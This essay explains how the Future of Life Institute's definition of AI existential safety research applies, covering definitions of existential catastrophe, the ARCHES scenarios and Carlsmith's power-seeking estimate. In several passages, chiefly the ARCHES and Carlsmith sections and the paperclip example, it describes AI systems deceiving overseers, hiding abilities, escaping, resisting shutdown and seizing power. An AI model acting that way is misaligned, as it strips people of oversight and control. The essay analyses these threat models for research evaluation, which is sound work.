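# Defining AI Existential Safety Research: How to Judge Which Work Counts

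## The two-part definition and its terms

AI existential safety research is research that aims to lower the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Human extinction is the standard example. Existential risk (often "x-risk") is the risk of such a catastrophe. The field is part of AI safety, the much larger body of work on preventing or reducing harm from AI systems at any scale.

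A proposal can be labeled "AI safety" without having anything to do with existential catastrophe. Suppose a grant reviewer has money for preventing such catastrophes and receives two proposals with "AI safety" in the title. One applicant wants to stop self-driving cars from hitting cyclists in heavy rain. The other wants to test whether a language model that behaves well while people watch it would deceive them when doing so would be advantageous. The car project may well save more lives this decade, but it is probably still the wrong use of this money, and the reviewer should give the applicant a reason based on more than instinct.

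The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* is a one-page attempt to give a reason for counting work as AI existential safety research or excluding it. The Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from powerful technology. It wrote the definition for its own research fellowships.

### What the page contains

The definition has two parts, and a project needs to meet only one of them.

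Part one covers analysis of the "most probable ways" in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and of which types of research could minimise the risk. The Institute gives two examples. In the first, a researcher lists technical problems and argues that solving them would reduce existential risk, or argues that an existing list is misguided. A critique of a safety agenda can therefore qualify as well as the agenda itself. In the second, a researcher concretely specifies properties of AI systems that make a catastrophe significantly more or less likely, and provides ways to measure them. A tendency to deceive overseers is an obvious candidate, but to fit the example, the researcher would also have to provide a way to measure it.

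Part two covers technical research that "could, if successful," help humanity bring the existential risk from "highly impactful AI technology" down to "extremely low levels". Here there are five examples:

- interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and verification (checking that a model meets a specification), to the extent that they help people analyse whether the system could cause a catastrophe in situations unlike the ones it has met so far;
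- work to ensure that an AI system's objectives give it no incentive for existentially risky behaviour, such as deceiving its human overseers or piling up resources;
- formalisms, that is, mathematical frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI systems, to the extent that the reasoning helps to predict and mitigate catastrophes;
- protection of advanced AI technology against cyberattacks on its integrity;
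- solutions to problems that part-one research has picked out as important, or benchmarks (standard tests) that make it easier for other AI researchers to work on those problems.

The last example connects the two parts. Analysis under part one produces a list of problems, and a technical project that solves one of them can then claim to qualify under part two. The technical researcher can cite somebody else's argument instead of making one, but the project's claim is only as good as the argument it cites.

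The entries on interpretability and formalisms include the phrase "to the extent that", which makes eligibility a matter of degree. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes interpretability work that found parts of a neural network that detect curves and others that detect dogs' heads. How much of this work counts as existential safety research depends on how far it helps anyone foresee catastrophic behaviour in a more capable system, which has to be argued separately. The cybersecurity entry has no such phrase, so on a literal reading, a project on protecting an advanced model from tampering needs no further argument. As an example of part two, though, it presumably still has to meet part two's opening sentence.

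Only part two is limited to technical research, so an economist or lawyer who studies how AI could lead to a catastrophe could qualify under part one. A draft treaty doesn't clearly fit either part. The Institute has run a separate fellowship for work on US–China AI governance.

Two kinds of work do not count automatically. One is mitigating catastrophes that are not existential, and the Institute's examples are keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding and keeping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race. The other is making AI systems more competent in general, for instance by improving generative modelling or by building agents that can pursue an objective when they see only part of their surroundings. Either kind can still count if researchers do it as part of "a coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it to minimise existential risk. To have a case under this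 coherent-plan condition, the applicant with the car proposal would have to go beyond the safety of cyclists and explain how the method would carry over to far more powerful systems, and which catastrophe it would then help to prevent.

On its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, the Future of Life Institute says it believes work on non-existential harms is valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. It does not similarly describe work that raises general competence as valuable.

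Most of the difficulty in using the definition comes from four short phrases:

- "Most probable" narrows part one to the likelier pathways, a pathway being a causal story that leads from the development or use of AI to a catastrophe. Yet experts do not agree on which pathways those are: Burden et al. cite a survey in which prominent researchers differed considerably on exactly this point.
- "Could, if successful" lets a reviewer assume that a project works and ask what would follow, so a long shot is not disqualified for being a long shot. What would have to follow is demanding, since "extremely low" is a high bar, although the research need only "assist" in reaching it.
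- "To the extent that" gives a sliding scale and no cut-off.
- "Coherent plan" comes with no required length or format, and with no indication of who decides whether a plan coheres.

Short versions of the definition tend to omit these phrases. The entry for the *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* in the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' listing of outside funding reproduces the two parts but leaves out the examples and the two kinds of work that do not count automatically. It keeps "most probable" and "could, if successful" but omits "to the extent that" and "coherent plan". Someone with a car-safety project who read only this entry would have little warning that the project needed a plan.

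### The fellowships

The money for the grants came from cryptocurrency. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, announced a multi-year, $25 million grants programme for reducing existential risk and credited the generosity of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and the community around the Shiba Inu token. Buterin says in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* that Shiba Inu's creators had sent him half of the token's supply to promote it. He has also said that his gift does not mean he agrees with the Institute's present political stance on AI. In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute describes the gift as unconditional and says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, so the definition is the Institute's rather than his.

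The Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2021 Newsletter* lists the first application deadlines as 29 October 2021 for PhD students and 5 November for postdoctoral researchers, with no restriction on the country of the applicant or the university. The PhD award pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, the UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. Short-listed applicants can also claim back the application fees for up to five PhD programmes. According to the institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, the postdoctoral award pays $80,000 a year, plus the same $10,000 for research expenses as the PhD award. The stipends have not changed since 2021. A postdoctoral applicant also needs a mentor at the host institution, usually a professor, who promises support in writing.

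Both awards also carry a condition unrelated to the content of the research. Fellows must confirm that they know the Institute considers it "a net negative for humanity" to go from the fellowship to a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong binding regulation, even to work on its safety team. They must also agree that if they take such a job within two years of finishing the fellowship, they will give half of their gross pay each month, and half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both sides accept. The Institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as companies of this kind.

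The stated purpose of the job condition is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest", and the Institute applies a similar rule to itself by refusing donations from AI companies. Whether a project on deceptive behaviour in language models meets part two of the definition does not depend on where its author works three years later. A researcher can therefore have a project that plainly qualifies and still be unable or unwilling to take the fellowship. The job condition should be considered when advising an applicant but ignored when counting papers.

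The reverse mistake is to treat everything the programme produces as existential safety research. The Institute names 17 recipients of its PhD award and four of its postdoctoral award, and lists some of their papers as results. Several concern attacks on language models' safeguards or the limits of current training methods. One uses language processing to study how content moderation differs between countries, and another tests language models for democratic or authoritarian leanings. Either of these last two papers could belong to a coherent plan, but appearing on a funder's list of results does not show that it does.

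The fellowships are closed for now. The last deadlines were 21 November 2025 for the PhD award and 5 January 2026 for the postdoctoral one, and the Institute says it will take no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction. It gives no date for reopening. The Institute also runs a membership scheme for researchers under the same "AI existential safety" label, but with looser wording. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Membership Community Accepting Submissions* invites AI researchers who want artificial general intelligence, "if ever developed", to be safe and beneficial. Many people would fit that description without having a project that meets either part of the definition.

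### Neighbouring terms

Researchers often use "AI safety", "alignment" and "existential safety" interchangeably. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, objected to this in a 2020 essay, *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*. He defined the three terms separately, along with AI ethics and AI governance. The table paraphrases his definitions and gives an example for each.

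| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size | Keeping a self-driving car from crashing |
| AI existential safety | Preventing AI from posing risks to humanity whose moral significance is at least comparable to extinction | Finding out whether a powerful system would resist being shut down |
| AI alignment | Getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants | Training an assistant to help its user instead of merely winning approval |
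| AI ethics | Principles that AI developers and systems should follow | Arguing about what fairness requires of software that predicts reoffending |
| AI governance | Identifying and enforcing norms for AI developers and systems | Making developers show that their software meets a fairness standard |

Existential safety is a special case of safety, and most safety projects fall outside it. Critch grants that "AI safety" is a useful label for a coalition, but he warns against assuming that people who use the phrase mean existential safety.

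Generalisation can connect ordinary safety work to the special case of existential safety. Critch and Krueger (2020) argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that a solution to a present-day problem, such as the danger autonomous vehicles pose to individual lives, could improve existential safety if it kept working for much more powerful systems. A technique that worked today and failed later could do harm, because people would trust it. The word "generalizing" in the coherent-plan condition expresses much the same idea, which is why the condition requires more than a remark that cars and superintelligences both need to be safe.

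Alignment is neither a part of existential safety nor a guarantee of it. A film recommender that suggests what its user really wants to watch is aligned in Critch's sense, but its alignment doesn't help to prevent a catastrophe. Conversely, if several companies each had a powerful AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted, the systems' combined effect could still be a disaster that none of the owners chose. Critch and Krueger stress that a catastrophe need not be traceable to any single system. In his 2020 essay, Critch complained that alignment research mostly studied one person and one system, and he thought progress of that kind was inadequate for existential safety. He said this worry was about half of his motivation for writing the essay. A reviewer who reads "alignment" in a proposal should therefore look for the catastrophe that the work would help to prevent, just as with "safety".

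Critch saw ethics and governance research as more closely tied to existential safety than one might expect. He argued that governments and professional bodies rarely impose a requirement that seems technically impossible, so a computer scientist who shows in advance that a requirement can be met makes it easier to impose. He considered this the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety, which partly explains why he rated work on accountability and fairness well above work on robustness. Others might disagree, because the argument depends on several political steps between the research and its effect on safety. Under the Institute's definition, a fairness project would still have to set out those steps as a plan.

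### Where the term came from

People worried about existential risk from AI before the term "AI existential safety" existed. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage, and the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and wrote about "Friendly AI". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public in 2014. Burden et al. retrospectively describe this history as that of AI existential safety.

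Critch and Krueger's report, dated June 2020, is an early use of "existential safety" for a field of technical research. They wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that covered existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They examined 29 research directions for their possible benefit to existential safety and noted the harmful side effects of each. They took human extinction as the outcome to avoid because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. In his essay later that year, Critch widened the target to include any risk of comparable moral significance, and he expected the term to become more popular.

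The term "AI existential safety" caught on with the help of the Future of Life Institute's money. When the Institute announced its grants in 2021, it described a planned postdoctoral fellowship as "for AI Safety". By 23 September, when Critch's research centre advertised the awards, the phrase had become "AI existential safety". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) explains the term to newcomers as, essentially, things aimed at reducing existential risk from AI, and refers readers to the Institute's page for a precise definition. That definition names no source. The dates fit the Institute having taken the term from Critch and Krueger, but this is a guess.

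The Institute may have borrowed the words, but it used its own criterion. Critch and Krueger's 2020 report focused on extinction, while Critch's essay used moral significance, as did Burden et al. in 2023. The Institute's criterion is the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. If billions of people lived on under a machine-enforced tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, that future would fall outside the 2020 report's focus but very probably inside the Institute's definition.

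## Which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe

A reviewer must first know what outcome a project is supposed to prevent and whether that outcome would be existential. The Future of Life Institute's criterion, the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, closely follows wording that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used about two decades earlier. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he called a risk existential if a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted such risks with global ones that are "endurable". A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable in this sense, because humanity could eventually recover.

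### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, specified that he meant potential for "desirable future development". He also sorted existential risks into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, by which he means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum:

- human extinction, in which humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity;
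- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses for good or progress levels off;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the possible value and cannot put this right;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

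People who disagree about ethics can still agree on whether humanity has died out or stagnated, but to call a mature civilisation flawed or ruined, they have to decide what would have been valuable. Bostrom accepts that this makes existential risk partly an evaluative concept.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorted the outcomes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value. A post on these definitions for Convergence Analysis, a group that researches existential risk, quotes Ord's explanation that he left the threshold vague, but that "very little remains" of the potential in any existential catastrophe. An outcome can still count if a remote chance of recovery remains. A slow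 decline can also count, because Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which people may pass without noticing.

### Four ways to measure the loss

Neither Bostrom's definition nor Ord's explains how to measure potential. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares four approaches.

The simplest approach counts only extinction. Greaves specifies premature extinction, because humanity will die out eventually even if all goes well. She also takes "humanity" to mean intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, since evolving into a new species isn't necessarily a disaster. Even with these changes, the approach leaves out outcomes that she considers similarly bad, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

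A definition based on actual value would count any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could apply it with certainty at the time. If a dictatorship took over the world, people would not know whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe until they saw whether the dictatorship fell. The definition could also, oddly, count an ordinary act of kindness as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road, for example, could change who is born and so lead, by chance, to a tyranny a century later. Greaves thinks one could accept this result, because nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and so nobody would have had a reason not to help.

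Greaves prefers to use expected value, the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large fraction of that expected value. Leaving permanence aside, the condition is:

expected value before − expected value after > α × (expected value before − value of immediate extinction)

Here α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests that α could be 90%, though she also finds 50% reasonable. Immediate, painless extinction is the bottom of the scale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a simpler definition of the same kind in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They argued that potential "isn't binary", because an event can remove most of it without removing all of it.

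Bostrom, Ord and the Institute all use the remaining approach, loss of potential. Greaves considers three things that "potential" could mean:

- It could be the value of the best future that is still possible. Hardly anything would then reduce it, because some freak chance of recovery always remains. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together.
- It could be the value to expect if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. This would exclude many of the cases that people worry about, since a permanent dictatorship is a disaster precisely because people would not be acting as well as possible.
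- It could be expected value, taking into account how people are really likely to act. Greaves thinks this reading handles the cases correctly, but "potential" is then just another name for expected value.

She therefore concludes that the two approaches coincide under the best meaning of "potential", although she says her argument is not watertight. She would rather drop "potential" from the official definition.

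### A disaster with a 90% chance of recovery

Suppose a disaster kills 99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people, and the 80 million survivors have a 90% chance of full recovery. For simplicity, assume the future is worth 100 before the disaster or after a full recovery, and 0 if humanity dies out at once or fails to recover. The expected value after the disaster is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, so the disaster removes 10% of the future's expected value.

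| Approach | What matters | Is the disaster an existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 80 million people are alive | No |
| Actual value | The loss will turn out to be either 0 or 100 | Nobody knows yet; there is a 10% chance that it is |
| Expected value | The value falls from 100 to 90 | No, whether α is 50% or 90% |
| Potential, as the best possible future | The best future is still worth 100 | No |
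| Potential, as expected value | The value falls from 100 to 90 | No, whether α is 50% or 90% |

If α is 50%, the disaster would qualify only if the chance of recovery were below 50%. If α is 90%, the chance would have to be below 10%.

The calculation gives no weight to nearly 8 billion deaths, which looks monstrous. The justification is that the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

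A reviewer does not have to accept this. If only people already alive matter, the disaster destroys about 99% of what there was to lose, and it passes the test with either value of α. The 10% figure therefore depends on an ethical view about future people as well as the chance of recovery.

Even a reviewer who accepts the 10% figure should not reject a project just because the disaster it would prevent is not itself an existential catastrophe, since the disaster still brings a 10% risk of one. If the disaster had a 2% chance of happening this century, preventing it would reduce existential risk by 0.2 percentage points, other things being equal. People often confuse a risk with a catastrophe. The post for Convergence Analysis cites a paper on pandemics whose authors assumed a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", when they presumably meant an existential catastrophe.

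### A narrow or a wide target

Critch and Krueger focused narrowly on extinction and left out other global catastrophes. They found these "morally compelling" but thought that discussing them would require a lot of speculation, and that a definite outcome would help computer scientists have a more focused discussion. The narrow target has also attracted support. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority and named no other outcome of AI.

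Not everyone agrees that extinction is bad. Greaves points out that some philosophers give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, and that some think other species would be better off without humans. Someone who holds either view might not mind an early extinction but would probably still want to prevent a permanent tyranny. A target that includes tyranny as well as extinction can therefore win support from some people who would not support one limited to extinction.

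Critch's later test is wider, covering any outcome with moral significance comparable to extinction, and he believed it was fairly consistent with Bostrom's usage. It includes the tyranny but requires a moral comparison that nobody can make precisely, and people will disagree about what else it includes. In 2002, Bostrom classed the genocide of a people as a local disaster. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide fits his own definition because its perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth permanently. On an expected-value reading, the word "potential" cannot settle whether genocide fits, because the answer depends on how much of the future's value a person thinks those ways of life contain.

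The Institute's target is also broad, but an applicant working to prevent human extinction can ignore most of this dispute. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise such people to write "extinction risk", which everyone understands, and to use "existential risk" only when they need it.

### Loss of control with everyone alive

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "permanent human disempowerment" as an endpoint separate from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Humans must have lost both their meaningful influence and any means of regaining it. This would be the case if AI systems ran every economy, army and government, and everyone was alive and comfortable, but no human decision could ever change anything important again. The process need not begin with an acute disaster, so the number of deaths would not show how serious it was.

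Under an extinction-only target, this outcome does not count. Under an expected-value definition, it depends on what the AI systems do with their power and on how much human self-government is worth. A reviewer who expected the systems to deliver 80% of the value humans would otherwise have achieved would put the loss at 20%, which is too small to count under either value of α. Another reviewer might agree about everything the systems would do, but think that a future in which people decide nothing has lost most of its value. Greaves mainly discusses welfare, but she allows that a large enough loss of another kind of value could qualify.

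Bostrom's 2013 paper gives a reason to count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if it looks pleasant. Humanity may be badly mistaken about what is good, so it is very valuable to keep the ability to notice mistakes and change course. People who permanently lose control also lose that ability. The Institute very likely means to include such cases, since it asked in its 2023 open letter, which Brookings quotes, whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Under its definition, a project to prevent permanent disempowerment should normally pass this first test.

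### A lasting dictatorship

Bostrom suggested in 2002 that a small group could form a stable, repressive world government if it controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. Nearly everyone agrees that this outcome would be terrible, but they disagree about how long it would last. In one of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of ever falling. If life under the regime is worth 0 and its fall would restore the full 100, the expected value drops from 100 to 1. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. If the regime had a 30% chance of falling, the loss would be 70%, which is enough if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

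Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone can pick out the wrong event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable regime that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under an extinction-only definition, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe, although the regime's takeover did most of the damage. A fund that used this definition would support research on the volcano but not on preventing the takeover.

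Greaves also considers a regime that advanced AI has made permanent, a fact known only to its inner circle. When the public finds out, expectations for the future collapse, but the discovery has not made the future any worse. Her definition therefore covers only what an event causes, not what it reveals. Similarly, a safety test that uncovers alarming behaviour in a powerful system is bad news but not itself a harm.

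### Replacement by AI successors

Whether it would be an existential catastrophe for AI systems to replace humanity entirely depends on what "humanity" means. Critch and Krueger were concerned with the survival of the human species, so for them it would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise uses "extinction" only for biological humans. Bostrom and Greaves use "humanity" as shorthand for a wider class of intelligent life from Earth. Ord, as quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans might create. Under these wider meanings, worthy successors could carry on humanity's potential, so replacement by them would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

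Whether successors are worthy depends partly on whether they can feel anything. Bostrom describes a future in which unconscious machines build a very wealthy civilisation with, arguably, nobody there to enjoy it. Ord includes replacing ourselves with machines incapable of feeling among his examples of dystopias that people might choose by mistake. Greaves notes that unfeeling machines might go on to create huge numbers of happy beings of some other kind, in which case the takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. These arguments all take an impartial view, and somebody with a special concern for human beings could object to the replacement however happy the successors were.

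The Institute gives human extinction as an example of an existential catastrophe, so reviewers don't need a theory of consciousness to decide that a project to stop AI from killing everyone targets one. A proposal to make sure that our AI successors are conscious would be harder to judge. One reviewer might think the work could save most of the future's value, while another might think it would only improve what happens after the catastrophe.

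### AI that is never built

Failing to develop advanced AI could itself count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 list included "technological arrest", in which technical difficulties prevent humanity from ever moving beyond its present condition. His 2013 definition of stagnation covers a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. Ord agrees that irrevocably giving up technological progress would qualify if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may lock in a terrible result.

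On an expected-value definition, whether a permanent ban on advanced AI counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how dangerous AI is and how good the future would be without it. Suppose everyone expects advanced AI to arrive, and the future with it is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, so its expected value is 50. If a future without AI would be worth 40, the ban removes only 20% of the expected value. If that future would be worth 2, the ban removes 96% and is an existential catastrophe. If it would be worth 60, the ban is an improvement.

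A delay is different from a permanent ban, at least for people who give future generations full weight. In 2013 Bostrom described a delay of even several million years as brief compared with the time available. But in 2002 he had noted that if what is desirable depends especially on people now alive, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would be dead. He did not try to resolve the question. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a conditional ban, to last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but those conditions might never be met.

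Both parts of the Institute's definition concern catastrophes that AI causes, which excludes stagnation caused by a lack of AI. A reviewer who applies the definition therefore doesn't need to consider the ethics of stagnation. A proposal to speed up AI development so that humanity doesn't stagnate might address an existential risk, but it would not be AI existential safety research.

### Handling disagreements about values

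Greaves cares less about which definition people choose than about whether they state it clearly. An applicant can do this briefly by naming the outcome and explaining why it would be permanent and roughly how much it would destroy. The reviewer can then keep the facts fixed and check whether the project would still pass under different values, for example if only living people mattered, or if human self-government had no value of its own. If it passes every time, the reviewer doesn't need to settle the ethics. If it passes only on some views, the reviewer should record which value judgement decided the matter, so that a colleague can dispute it.

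Bostrom proposes that if we are unsure whether an outcome would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we have reason to prevent it. This rule supports counting a future of unfeeling machines as an existential catastrophe, for anyone who suspects it would be worthless and is certain it would be no improvement. It is less helpful for conscious successors or a permanent ban on AI, because some people think these would be good.

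A funder could also make the value judgements once, in advance, by publishing a list of outcomes that count. Greaves describes this general method as replacing evaluative terms with descriptive ones that pick out the important cases. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether a project guards against something on the list, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship. The list would reflect the opinions of the people who wrote it and could omit a danger they had not imagined. Bostrom guarded against this in his 2002 paper by including "something unforeseen" in every category, and a funder could do the same.

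## Judging research on how AI could cause a catastrophe

To meet part one of the Future of Life Institute's definition, an analysis of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe should set out a pathway in steps that a reader can check one at a time. It should also give a reason to think the pathway is among the most probable, and explain what researchers should work on if the analysis is right.

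Sceptical work can qualify too, because the Future of Life Institute accepts arguments that an existing list of problems is misguided. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim depends on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and that its leading philosophical defenders have not overcome the case for scepticism. If he is right, a research list designed around a sudden leap in intelligence has the wrong priorities. An essay that merely called the subject science fiction would not qualify, because it would not identify a step in the argument that fails.

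### Sorting scenarios by what went wrong

ARCHES, the 2020 report by Critch and Krueger, starts from a property that they call prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. Critch and Krueger suggest three abilities that might be sufficient:

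- doing science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined;
- copying itself and using up resources too fast for anyone to intervene;
- manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources.

None of these requires an AI system to be better than humans at everything. A virus can kill a far more intelligent host just by multiplying faster than the immune system can respond.

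Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment, a narrower use of the word than usual. They connect prepotence to extinction with their Human Fragility Argument. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and foods, whereas machines can already work under the ocean or on Mars. Most large, unstoppable changes to the Earth would therefore kill us unless somebody took care to prevent that.

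The argument is weakest where it compares an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, because companies don't choose their systems at random. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety, and don't claim to know how much would be enough.

Scenario types 1a to 1e are direct routes to deploying misaligned prepotent AI, and together they cover every case. Types 2a to 2d are social conditions that make the direct routes more likely, and this list is not meant to be complete.

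| Type | What goes wrong | What avoiding it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Uncoordinated development | No single team is responsible, for example because one group's system learns a missing ability from another group's open-source algorithm | Respected assessments of what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination |
| 1b. Unrecognised prepotence | The developers don't realise that the system is, or will become, unstoppable | A theory for recognising prepotence, even in systems that hide their abilities |
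| 1c. Unrecognised misalignment | The developers know the system is powerful but wrongly expect humanity to survive it | A rigorous discipline for aligning powerful systems and detecting misalignment |
| 1d. Involuntary deployment | The system gets out by accident, by theft or by its own efforts, or becomes dangerous after release | Ways for well-meaning developers to prevent harmful uses of their inventions |
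| 1e. Voluntary deployment | Somebody releases the system out of indifference, malice or confusion | Ways to stop misguided people from building and releasing such systems |
| 2a. Unsafe races | Competing teams take resources away from safety | Weaker incentives to take risks that society would not accept |
| 2b. Economic displacement | A machine economy no longer needs people, who lose their bargaining power | Mechanisms that keep humans, and AI aligned with them, economically relevant |
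| 2c. Enfeeblement | People who rely on AI become mentally or physically weaker | Agreed measures of cognitive and physical health, so that people notice a decline |
| 2d. Impaired discussion | Alarmism, politics, secrecy or science fiction prevents people from discussing the risk well | Attention to whether researchers feel able to say what they think |

ARCHES is useful under part one because each scenario leads to a kind of work, shown in the right-hand column. A reviewer can ask an applicant which row the project belongs to and whether it would produce the work listed there.

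The report contains much less about probability. Critch and Krueger say they are not trying to show that an AI catastrophe is likely, and they do not rank their types. They think any particular route to extinction is improbable, but that the chance of extinction by some route is much higher. An applicant who cites type 1c has therefore identified a possibility, and still has to argue that it is one of the likelier ones.

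### Putting numbers on the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made that kind of argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

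| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with a high impact, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
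| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The table helps people identify exactly which claims they disagree about. Someone who thinks both 40% figures should be 60% gets 11.6%, more than double Carlsmith's first answer, and can trace the difference to those two claims. Different kinds of research also address different premises. Work on training methods bears mainly on how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, while work on detecting and containing misbehaviour bears on whether it can grow into a permanent loss of control.

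Multiplying probabilities can make an argument look more exact than it is. One problem is that the result depends on how many steps the author divides the path to catastrophe into. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, even though every step looks likely. An author who feels obliged to leave some doubt at every step can push almost any prediction close to zero by adding steps.

It is also hard for forecasters to truly assume that the earlier steps have happened. The 40% for a permanent loss of power applies to a world in which AI systems have already done enormous damage by seeking power. That world would probably be worse at controlling AI than ours looks today, which is a reason to raise the figure. But a disaster on that scale might frighten governments into acting, which is a reason to lower it. A forecaster who imagines the present world instead will miss both effects.

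Finally, Carlsmith's 5% covers only one pathway and is not an estimate of the total existential risk from AI. If a dictator ordered an obedient AI system to seize power for him, the power-seeking would be intended, so Carlsmith's third and fourth premises would not describe it.

Some philosophers instead ask how humanity could survive. They start with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false, which can happen in four ways, called "survival stories". Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do exist, they might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

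Suppose a forecaster gives scientific obstacles a 10% chance. If they don't appear, she gives a ban 10%. If there is no ban, she gives harmless goals 50%, and if the goals aren't harmless, she gives detection 20%. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 32%. The arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's, but a doubtful forecaster tends to get a higher probability of catastrophe this way, because she is doubting ways to survive instead of steps towards catastrophe. A reviewer who sees only one calculation could ask the author to try the other and explain any large gap between the answers.

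The stories also suggest different projects, from studying the limits of current training methods to designing a ban that countries could verify. An applicant should be able to say which story the work would make more likely.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Carlsmith's path still includes AI systems that try to gain power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this kind of scenario has dominated the discussion and hidden another kind. In the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by superintelligent AI makes humanity extinct or cripples it beyond recovery. Her standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. It might eliminate people to prevent them from switching it off, and then turn everything into paperclips, because staying switched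 on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal.

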